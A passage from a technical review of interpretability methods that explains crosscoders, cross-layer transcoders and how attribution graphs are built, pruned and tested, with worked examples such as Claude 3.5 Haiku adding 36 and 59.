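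Lindsey and colleagues also looked for designs that need less compute. Limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers helped, but the loss rose steadily as the window shrank, and no width gave an especially good compromise. The weakly causal crosscoder used compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal one and slightly less efficiently than SAEs, but it needed three to four times as many features as the acausal crosscoder to match its performance. They still thought it promising for circuits. They added that, with code that skips inactive features, it might need less compute than SAEs, because most of its compute is in the decoders.

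The decoder vectors show where each feature is present. Most features were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it. Some faded abruptly, but many kept substantial decoder vectors across most or all of the model. Cross-layer superposition would produce this pattern, but so could one layer creating a feature outright and the next amplifying it. Lindsey and colleagues say that circuit analysis would be needed to distinguish the two.

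The decoder vectors' directions were more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even where the feature remained strong. A further experiment suggests why. It used a crosscoder that read only the input to an MLP layer but reconstructed both the input and the output. The crosscoder's features fell into three clear groups: those present only in the input, only in the output, and in both. For the features in both, the input and output directions were only weakly aligned on average. MLP layers seem to pass many features on without a nonlinear change, but in a different direction.

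This drift matters for what counts as one feature. Yun and colleagues had earlier fitted a single dictionary to all layers, which meant that a feature was the same at two layers if it had the same direction in both. In a crosscoder, a feature is the same at two layers if it is active on the same data, whatever its direction. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, also trained one SAE on every layer's residual stream. They found that individual features were often active at only one layer, although they had expected features that became active at a token to stay active in later layers. Drifting directions would help explain that result. The crosscoder's criterion for sameness is the best argument that it is more than an architectural variant, because it changes what researchers take a feature to be.

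Crosscoders can also compare models, if the activations come from two models instead of two layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the same layer of the base model it was fine-tuned from. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, but most of those were not immediately interpretable.

### The cross-layer transcoder

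A CLT shares features across layers, as a crosscoder does, and predicts MLP outputs, as a transcoder does. The October 2024 note reports only preliminary experiments with CLTs but suggests using them with frozen attention patterns, as Ameisen and colleagues did five months later.

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $y^\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. The features at layer $\ell$ have activations

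$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell\right)$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT then predicts each MLP output from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}$ holds the decoder vectors with which features at layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. The prediction for layer 3, for example, is the sum of what the features at layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. All the features train together on a loss with two parts:

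$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c\, \|W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\|\, a^\ell_i\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined into one. The constants $\lambda$ and $c$ set the penalty's strength and shape. Because tanh is almost linear for small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones, every strongly active feature adds about the same penalty, and the total is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

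This penalty uses the joint length of the decoder vectors, not the sum of their lengths as in the 2024 experiments. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of 16 layers has a joint length of 4, compared with a sum of 16. The CLT's loss therefore favors merging more than the earlier loss did. Some of the simplicity of CLT circuits comes from the loss the researchers chose, so it isn't independent evidence that the merged pieces are a single unit in the model.

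If every decoder vector that crosses from one layer to another is zero, a CLT reduces to a set of per-layer transcoders. With the same number of features, the best possible CLT therefore can't have a higher training loss than the best possible set of per-layer transcoders. It also has far more parameters. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model whose first layer has no MLP, which leaves 17 layers to imitate. A feature at the first of these has 17 decoder vectors, one at the second has 16, and one at the last has a single decoder vector. With $N$ features per layer, the total is

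$$N(17 + 16 + \dots + 1) = 153N$$

Per-layer transcoders have $17N$ decoder vectors, so the CLT has nine times as many. This ratio is $(L+1)/2$, so it grows with depth. Each feature has one encoder vector in either design, which brings the CLT to five times as many parameters in total ($170N$ vectors to $34N$). A fair comparison has to account for the extra parameters, and a later section covers the measured gains.

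Ameisen and colleagues suspect that many of these decoder parameters may be unnecessary. A CLT could perhaps learn one linear map between each pair of layers and apply it to all features, instead of learning a separate decoder vector for every feature at every later layer. This would fit with MLP layers passing on many features in new directions, but only if the layers changed the directions of different features in a similar way.

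### From a chain to one feature

Models contain chains of near-copies, plausibly because information written early fades unless later layers write it again. In many models, the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially from layer to layer. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so early information becomes fainter relative to the rest. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time the information is rewritten.

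Take a direction $u$ that stands for Copenhagen, and suppose that the MLP layers at layers 1, 2 and 3 write it to the stream in amounts of 1, 1 and 2. Per-layer transcoders need three features to imitate this:

- The first responds to the word and writes $u$.
- The second reads the 1 that is now in the stream and writes another $u$.
- The third reads the total of 2 and writes $2u$.

A Denmark feature at layer 4 that reads along $u$ then receives an input of 4. Each Copenhagen feature has an edge to every later feature, so the graph has four features, six edges and a longest path of three steps.

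A CLT can do the same with one Copenhagen feature at layer 1, whose decoder vectors for the three layers are $u$, $u$ and $2u$. Its predictions for the MLP outputs are identical to those of the three separate features. The Denmark feature still receives 4, but now through one edge. In general, the virtual weight from feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ to feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector $e_t$ with the sum of everything the earlier feature has written by then:

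$$V_{st} = e_t \cdot \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}$$

where $d_s^\ell$ is the decoder vector with which $s$ writes to layer $\ell$. In the example this is $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$. Like the weights between per-layer transcoder features, it is the same on every prompt.

Both descriptions are exact, so their reconstruction error is the same. The sparsity penalty is lower for the CLT's description, which has one active feature instead of three. Something similar happened in a trained CLT. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 in the per-layer graph that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1. If the original model works through the chain step by step, the shorter graph misdescribes its computation. A later section examines this risk.

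The CLT can also handle the computation split across two layers that motivated the crosscoder. A feature that reads at layer 5 can write one half of the result to layer 5's MLP output and the other half to layer 6's. This works only if everything the computation needs is in the residual stream at layer 5. If an attention head in layer 6 brings in part of the input, a feature that reads at layer 5 can't use it, and the CLT needs another feature at a later layer.

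### Do the features really span layers?

The 2024 note judged how widely a feature spreads by the lengths of its decoder vectors. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that this measure is misleading. They trained acausal crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight places in the residual stream, all in the middle layers, of GPT2-small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. They then computed two scores for each feature, both of the form

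$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

For the first score, norm coherence, $S_i^\ell$ is the length of feature $i$'s decoder vector at layer $\ell$. For the second, functional coherence, $S_i^\ell$ is the average relative change in the feature's activation when the researchers set that layer's input to the crosscoder to zero. Both scores range from 1, when only one layer contributes, to 8, when all layers contribute equally.

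Norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence averaged about 2. The features wrote to nearly all the layers, yet their activations depended mainly on one or two. But a functional coherence of 2 doesn't necessarily mean that a feature depends on exactly two layers. If removing one layer changes the activation by 80% and removing each of the other seven changes it by 10%, the score is $1.5/0.8$, or about 1.9.

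Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure of the crosscoder. A language model judge found only 128 to 405 features with a shared meaning in each standard crosscoder, and thousands that tracked surface patterns such as digits or punctuation. On simple classification tasks, crosscoder features scored 13 to 18 points lower than SAE features in three of the four models and about two points higher in GPT2-small. Reconstruction was worse than with SAEs in all four. These results seem to contradict the 2024 result, but Lindsey and colleagues compared equal total numbers of features, while Demou and colleagues gave both methods the same training settings, which would allow the eight SAEs eight times as many features in total as the crosscoder.

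Their alternative, the fmxcoder, makes two changes. It builds the encoder and decoder vectors for all layers from a shared set of components, and it randomly hides whole layers from the encoder during training so that the encoder has to rely on several layers. In Pythia-410M, functional coherence stayed near 2 with the shared components alone but doubled with both changes. With both changes, the judge found between 1,195 and 3,319 features with a shared meaning in each model.

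However, the results do not show that wider reading makes features more useful. The fmxcoder without hidden layers classified better than the one with hidden layers in all four models, by about five to nine points, and reconstructed the activations slightly better. Most of the improvement on those measures therefore seems to come from the shared components, although these did not raise functional coherence in the model for which Demou and colleagues show its distribution. This gives some support to the suggestion that CLT features don't each need their own decoder vector for every layer, but Demou and colleagues tested residual-stream crosscoders, not CLTs, and ran each main experiment only once.

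A functional coherence of 2 is a problem if the aim is to find features that several layers represent jointly, but less so if the aim is to remove duplicates. A feature that persists through eight layers has to appear in the reconstruction of all eight, though the crosscoder can detect it from one. The weakly causal crosscoder was designed to work this way.

The CLT's encoders each read only one layer, so its functional coherence would be 1 whatever it had learned, and that low score isn't evidence against it. A CLT feature is cross-layer because it writes to multiple layers. If anything, the finding that crosscoder features rely on one or two layers even when they can read eight suggests that reading only one may not be much of a limitation. That inference is weak, because the residual stream carries much the same information from layer to layer.

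The warning about decoder lengths is more relevant. Ameisen and colleagues report that some CLT features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the end of the model, and most fall in between. Long decoder vectors are more informative here than in a residual-stream crosscoder, where a feature that merely stays in the stream needs a decoder vector at every layer. A CLT reconstructs only what each MLP layer newly adds. Still, a long decoder vector doesn't show that the model's later computation depends on what the feature writes there. An equivalent test for CLTs would be to remove a feature's decoder vectors one layer at a time and measure how much the later features and the model's output change.

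## How is an attribution graph built from a cross-layer transcoder?

A trained CLT has up to millions of features with fixed weights between them. To explain why a model gave a particular answer to a prompt, a researcher has to find the few features that mattered. Ameisen and colleagues do this with an attribution graph, which connects the prompt's tokens to the model's next token through the features active on that prompt.

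### The replacement model and its local version

The first step is to run the replacement model, which is the language model with the CLT in place of its MLP layers. Attention works as usual.

Its errors accumulate. The CLT learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model each layer works with activations that earlier reconstruction errors have already altered. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer research model, the replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for half of the test prompts. (The researchers had left out tokens that the original model got wrong or found very easy.)

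A model that often gives a different answer from the original is a poor guide to why the original answered as it did. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the factors by which it rescales the residual stream, and the difference between each MLP output and the CLT's prediction of it. They treat all of these as constants. If an MLP's output is 5.0 in some direction and the CLT predicts 4.6, the local replacement model adds 0.4. The local replacement model's activations and outputs therefore match the original's exactly on that prompt.

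That match is not evidence that the CLT is good, because the error terms would make the match exact even if the CLT predicted zero everywhere. The error terms are also specific to the prompt, so changing one word makes them wrong. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. A later section covers whether the two models also respond similarly when researchers disturb them.

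### Why freezing makes the edges linear

The graph is meant to divide each feature's activity among its causes. This is simple if the causes act linearly, so that their contributions add up and doubling a cause doubles its contribution. In a transformer layer, the MLP neurons, the normalisation and the attention pattern are all nonlinear. The method therefore replaces the neurons with the transcoder and freezes the normalisation and the attention pattern.

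Normalisation divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size. In a simplified version, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If an earlier feature doubles the first component, the vector becomes (6, 4), which has length 7.2 and normalises to (0.83, 0.55). The second component has shrunk although nothing acted on it, so the two contributions are no longer separate. If the researcher freezes the denominator at 5, the result is (1.2, 0.8), where the first component has doubled and the second is unchanged. Some forms of normalisation also subtract the vector's mean, but that step is already linear, so Mazur and colleagues freeze only the denominator.

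An attention head is harder to handle because a feature can change what the head copies from a token or how much weight it gives that token, and only the first effect is linear. The head forms a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each token it could attend to. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. If these attention weights are frozen, a head that gives a token a weight of 0.6 passes on 0.6 times whatever it copies from that token, however the features change.

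The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation threshold, so a feature's value before the threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that these direct effects are exact but don't account for a feature's effect on attention patterns.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node:

- a feature node for each feature active at a given token position
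- an embedding node for each token of the prompt
- error nodes for what the CLT failed to reconstruct
- output nodes for the likeliest next tokens.

Researchers can choose how many next tokens to include. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source version of the method in *circuit-tracer* that includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability.

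The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a linear weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t \cdot J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, d_s^{\ell}$$

As before, $d_s^\ell$ is the decoder vector with which the source writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ carries a vector from the source's token position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$. It adds up every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, including routes through several heads in succession. It leaves out routes through other MLP layers because those appear in the graph as paths through other features.

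If the information stays in the residual stream at one token, $J$ only applies the frozen rescaling, so $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight from the previous section, up to that rescaling. Any route through an attention head also depends on the attention pattern, so the full weight varies from prompt to prompt, and only part of it is a fixed property of the replacement model.

Suppose a target feature has a value of 2.0 before its threshold, and the graph shows three incoming edges:

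| Source | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier feature | activation 2 × weight 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Token embedding | fixed input | 0.4 |
| Error node | fixed input | 0.2 |
| Total | | 2.0 |

The earlier feature accounts for 70% of the target's value. Assume the target has an activation of 2.0 and a threshold of 1.0. Halving the earlier feature's activation lowers the target by 0.7 to 1.3, as the edge predicts. But if the researcher switches the earlier feature off, the remaining total of 0.6 is below the threshold, so the target's activation falls to 0. An edge therefore shows exactly how much of the target's value came from the source, but it doesn't always predict what would happen without that source.

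The 0.2 from the error node has no explanation, because error nodes have no incoming edges. Such contributions are sometimes small enough to ignore, but not always. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models, for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal.

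The graph also omits inactive features, which can matter when the model's behavior depends on a feature staying inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar people suppress them. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so they have no nodes in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

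For each target, the researchers compute the edges with a backward pass, the procedure that normally calculates gradients during training. One pass gives all of the target's incoming edges, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

### Pruning the graph

With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and a node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output.

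In the example, the earlier feature supplies 0.7 of the target's input. If the target supplies 0.6 of the output node's input, that path has a strength of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the earlier feature also has a direct edge that supplies 0.2 of the output's input, its total influence is 0.62. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

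Because of the absolute values, a feature that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it, and two strong edges that cancel each other out both count in full.

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and then, among the remaining edges, those that account for about 98% of the influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. They call the thresholds arbitrary, and other groups use different ones. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, uses 80% for nodes and 95% for edges.

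The table shows how the node threshold affects one graph, for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that the graph explains, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

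A graph small enough to read in full therefore leaves out a good deal of what the larger graph explains.

### Grouping features into supernodes

Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes, many with nearly the same role. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", and each responds to different spellings or contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them into a supernode. The boxes in their simplified diagrams are supernodes.

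The need for supernodes comes partly from a weakness of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each "say during" feature fired on only some of the prompts, and the features became narrower as the CLT grew. A mechanism that a person would describe in one phrase can therefore be spread over several features, which can vary between prompts.

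The researchers group features by hand, using whatever similarity matters for the claim they want to make. They tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. Grouping by hand gives them considerable freedom in how they interpret the graph, and they acknowledge that it is subjective and probably loses information. Later work has tried to automate the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) clusters the features of finished graphs so that labelling them takes less work, and *ADAG* (2026) clusters and describes the nodes of graphs made from neurons.

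### Testing the graph by intervention

The graph describes the local replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model are hypotheses. To test them, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation, insert the changed output into the original model, and check whether later features and the final answer respond as the graph predicts.

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so an experiment that changes the feature can count its effect twice. Suppose a researcher adds the feature's decoder vectors to layers 2 and 3 as the model runs. If layer 2's output normally helps cause layer 3's output, the addition at layer 2 already changes layer 3, and the addition at layer 3 counts the same effect again. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance for a range of layers and fixing the outputs at those values. MLP layers after that range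 run freely, and attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

Some of the predictions are almost certain to succeed. If the graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, then suppressing A will almost automatically reduce B, because the experiment repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge from A to B. The effects on C and the word are a better test of the graph.

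The researchers also chose interventions that were more likely to show an effect. They usually set features to the negative of their original value, because setting them to zero often did too little. They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They describe this validation as very coarse. It can confirm that one group of features pushes another in the expected direction, but it provides little evidence about whether individual edges have the right size.

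### How Claude adds 36 and 59

One of the clearest cases is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. To check what each feature does in addition, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where the feature fires.

The graph shows several calculations in parallel. In one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths work with approximate sizes, such as one where features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to a feature for sums around 92. The paths meet in a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95. Almost none of the features represent the full solution until the last few layers.

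The researchers call "_6 + _9" a lookup table feature, and there is a mathematical reason why the CLT needs such a step. Before its threshold, a feature's value is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If $f(x, y)$ is that value for the sum $x + y$, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be above its threshold for 1+4 and 2+3. At least one value on the right would then be above it too, so the feature would also fire on 1+3 or 2+4. No feature can therefore go straight from the individual numbers to a general sum. It needs intermediate features that recognise particular combinations.

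To test the graph, the researchers set each supernode to the negative of its original value. Suppressing the features for a final digit shut down the ones-digit path but left most of the magnitude path intact. When they suppressed the "_6" features, the model confidently answered 98. The magnitude path would give the 9 in the tens place, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the "around 30" or "around 59" features disrupted the magnitude path without affecting the ones-digit path.

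This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate. The explanation of the 8 is less certain, because by the same logic suppressing the "_9" features should give a number ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such arithmetic.

The graph covers only one sum. To find out whether the same connections are used in other sums, the researchers looked at the virtual weights between all features active on at least ten of the 10,000 prompts. Most of these connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from both "7 + 8" and "6 + 9" features.

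Virtual weights are much harder to read outside such a narrow domain, because of interference. Every feature reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so every pair whose layers allow it has some weight, even if the two features never fire together. In the 18-layer model, a significant share of even the very largest positive weights connected pairs that never fired together in about 150 million tokens. The researchers' partial remedy is to scale each weight $V_{ij}$, from source $i$ to target $j$, by how active the source tends to be when the target is active:

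$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives a score of zero to any pair of features that never fires together, and many more of the top connections become interpretable. But it also removes real connections in which one feature reliably prevents another from firing, and it can rank a tiny weight highly if the two features often fire together.

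In a companion paper, the same team used attribution graphs for nine case studies of how Claude 3.5 Haiku works, including how it plans ahead and handles different languages. In the case study on refusals, the team found that features for specific kinds of harm feed into general "harmful request" features.

### What frozen attention hides

Like the earlier transcoder circuits, an attribution graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph can't show. The graph can still explain "DAG" without this information, but in other cases, determining which tokens to attend to is most of the computation.

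Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Researchers had already explained this kind of copying, called induction, in small attention-only models. An attention head attends to the token after an earlier "Aunt" and copies it. The attribution graph has edges from "Sally" features to the output "Sally", so it explains only that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this is a kind of regression from earlier methods.

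The graph leaves out more of the explanation when the model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers asked when the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model chose B. The graph traces this choice to a feature on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to search by hand to find "correct answer" features on that option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

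Even a CLT that reconstructed the MLP layers perfectly would leave this gap, because the method takes the attention pattern as given. Ameisen and colleagues found that this makes the graph essentially useless for many prompts. *circuit-tracer* lists the same limitation, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also states that transcoder attributions don't explain how attention is routed.

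### Explaining where the model looks

The first detailed reply came from Anthropic four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score a head gives to a pair of tokens before softmax. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the token doing the looking and $x_k$ is the residual stream at the token it might attend to, the score is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. If each residual stream vector is a sum of features with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

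$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each term is the amount that a pair of features, one from each of the two tokens, adds to or subtracts from the score. If the two features have activations of 2 and 3 and the fixed weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The drawback is the number of terms, since a hundred active features at each token give 10,000 pairs.

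Kamath and colleagues also need to know which attention heads carry each edge of the graph. The number of possible routes through heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, they train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. This rules out chains of heads across layers, although several heads in the same layer can still share an edge. But it also puts the MLP layers back between the features, so the edges through them lose the linearity that had made transcoders attractive.

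With this method, the researchers could explain more of the earlier failures. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, heads at the second "Aunt" attend partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. An earlier step marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed this mark from the heads' input, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a choice. How the model computes those features is still unclear, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

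Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. They found one set of attention heads that responds when the colour and the fruit match and another that responds when they don't. Making the heads read "red" instead of "yellow" changed the answer from yes to no. They found no clear evidence for the mechanism one might expect, in which the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question.

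Softmax normalizes a head's scores across tokens, so the attention one token receives also depends on the scores of the others. Explaining the pattern may also require explaining why the other tokens received little attention. The pairwise terms contain that information, but researchers still have to look for it by hand.

### Replacing attention as well

Another approach is to train a more interpretable replacement for the attention layer, as transcoders do for the MLP. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several early attempts at Anthropic. They trained a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate the original layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the researchers ran into training problems they couldn't solve.

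Jermyn and colleagues had more success with multitoken transcoders, whose features move between tokens through a learned mixture of the original model's attention heads. When they limited each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that models spread attention features over several heads, much as they spread MLP features over neurons. But multitoken transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain why the model attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues call this their biggest remaining question.

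*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead. It trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections become exactly zero, then builds attribution graphs with CLTs. Over ten graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. These simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may have solved the same tasks differently.

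The most complete replacement so far uses low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which breaks an attention layer into many small units, only a few of which are active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered a clear graph for induction, though the model was too limited to show much else. By April 2026, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University had extended the approach to Qwen3-1.7B. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) explains that these graphs include both attention units and transcoder features as nodes, and that each attention unit comes with the pairs of features that made it attend where it did. These graphs may contain more error than CLT graphs. Kamath and colleagues had tried adding multitoken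 transcoders or attention SAEs to their graphs, and found that errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated.

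## Where did each part of the method come from?

Most parts of the attribution graph are older than the March 2025 paper that introduced it. The oldest comes from 1990s neuroscience, while the cross-layer transcoder appeared in an Anthropic note only five months before the paper. Several people proposed the per-layer transcoder, and some of them tried it briefly and moved on.

### Parts older than the language-model SAE

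SAEs belong to a family of techniques called sparse dictionary learning, which Ameisen and colleagues credit to neuroscientists. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites a 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field, who used sparse dictionary learning to model how the visual cortex might encode images. In 2023, at least two groups applied SAEs to language models at about the same time. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, acknowledged that others had independently taken up the approach in response to Anthropic's earlier paper on superposition, leading to a manuscript by Cunningham and colleagues.

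The idea of freezing attention patterns comes from the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues, who worked it out in detail only for attention-only models. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that the framework also discussed extending it to MLP layers, and they call that extension "essentially the approach used in this paper". In 2021, nobody had units for the MLP layer interpretable enough to make the extension useful.

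Lindsey and colleagues believe that the all-layer dictionary of Yun and colleagues (2021) was the first attempt to track features across layers without choosing the features in advance. In older, supervised versions, a researcher picks a property, such as a word's part of speech, and measures how well each layer represents it.

Researchers had also used simpler models to explain networks. Ameisen and colleagues compare their replacement model to two such approaches, causal abstraction and proxy models. In causal abstraction, a researcher writes down steps that might solve a task, such as adding two numbers and then adding a third. The researcher then checks whether changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching step. A proxy model is a more interpretable model that learns to behave like the original.

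These methods typically need a description of the task or some other supervision, whereas a CLT learns from the model's activations alone. This difference is substantial because a method that starts from a hypothesis can't easily find a mechanism nobody has thought of. Researchers still have to judge afterwards what each CLT feature means and which features belong together.

### The many proposers of the transcoder

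In late 2023, Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller released a set of SAEs for a small Pythia model, along with their training code. Their write-up, *Some Open Source Dictionaries and Dictionary Learning*, includes a short passage on "MLP stretchers", which were transcoders under another name. For example, a stretcher trained to imitate a layer with 1,024 neurons would have 16,384 neurons.

Max Li suggested the idea, and Dunefsky and colleagues cite it under Li's name. The reasoning was that features might be the neurons of a sufficiently large model. Marks and Mueller thought the resulting dictionaries seemed decent but decided not to pursue the idea and didn't connect it with circuits.

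The same network appears in the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of short research notes. Under the heading "Predicting Future Activations", Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah describe three experiments in predicting a later point in the model from an earlier one:

- from the MLP neurons' values before the activation function to their values after it
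- from the residual stream before the MLP layer to the layer's output, as in a transcoder
- from the residual stream before the attention layer to that layer's output, using a wide attention layer with some pressure towards sparsity.

The two MLP versions produced interpretable features, although the researchers couldn't yet say whether these were better or worse than SAE features. The attention version was at a very early stage. The note already contains the main argument for transcoders, that they make circuit analysis much easier. Anthropic presented this as a way to extend the linear analysis of 2021 to MLP features.

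Dunefsky and colleagues understate the work of both teams when they say the transcoder was "proposed, but not explored" in these two places, since each team had trained transcoders and looked at their features. But neither team published measurements of how well transcoders worked, or a circuit traced with one.

Slava Chalnev's *Sparse MLP Distillation*, written no later than May 2024, reports disappointing results from a longer attempt on a small two-layer model that writes children's stories. Distillation normally trains a small student network to imitate a larger one. Chalnev instead made the student four times as wide as the original MLP layer and added a sparsity penalty, out of concern that an SAE might learn features of the activations that are unrelated to what the layer computes. Korznikov and colleagues later found evidence to support this concern in their model with known units.

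About 29% of the student's features were near-copies of the original neurons' outputs, or roughly one copy for each neuron. Chalnev rated how consistent the text that activated each of the first 50 features of the student and of an SAE was, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Features | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Student: copies of neurons | 1.15 |
| Student: other features | 2.83 |
| SAE | 3.18 |

The student also had about three times the SAE's reconstruction error, and the copied neurons accounted for most of its performance. Chalnev concluded that the approach was worse than an SAE at finding interpretable features. The copies were an early example of a pattern that Shabalin and Piotrowski documented in 13 published transcoders in 2026.

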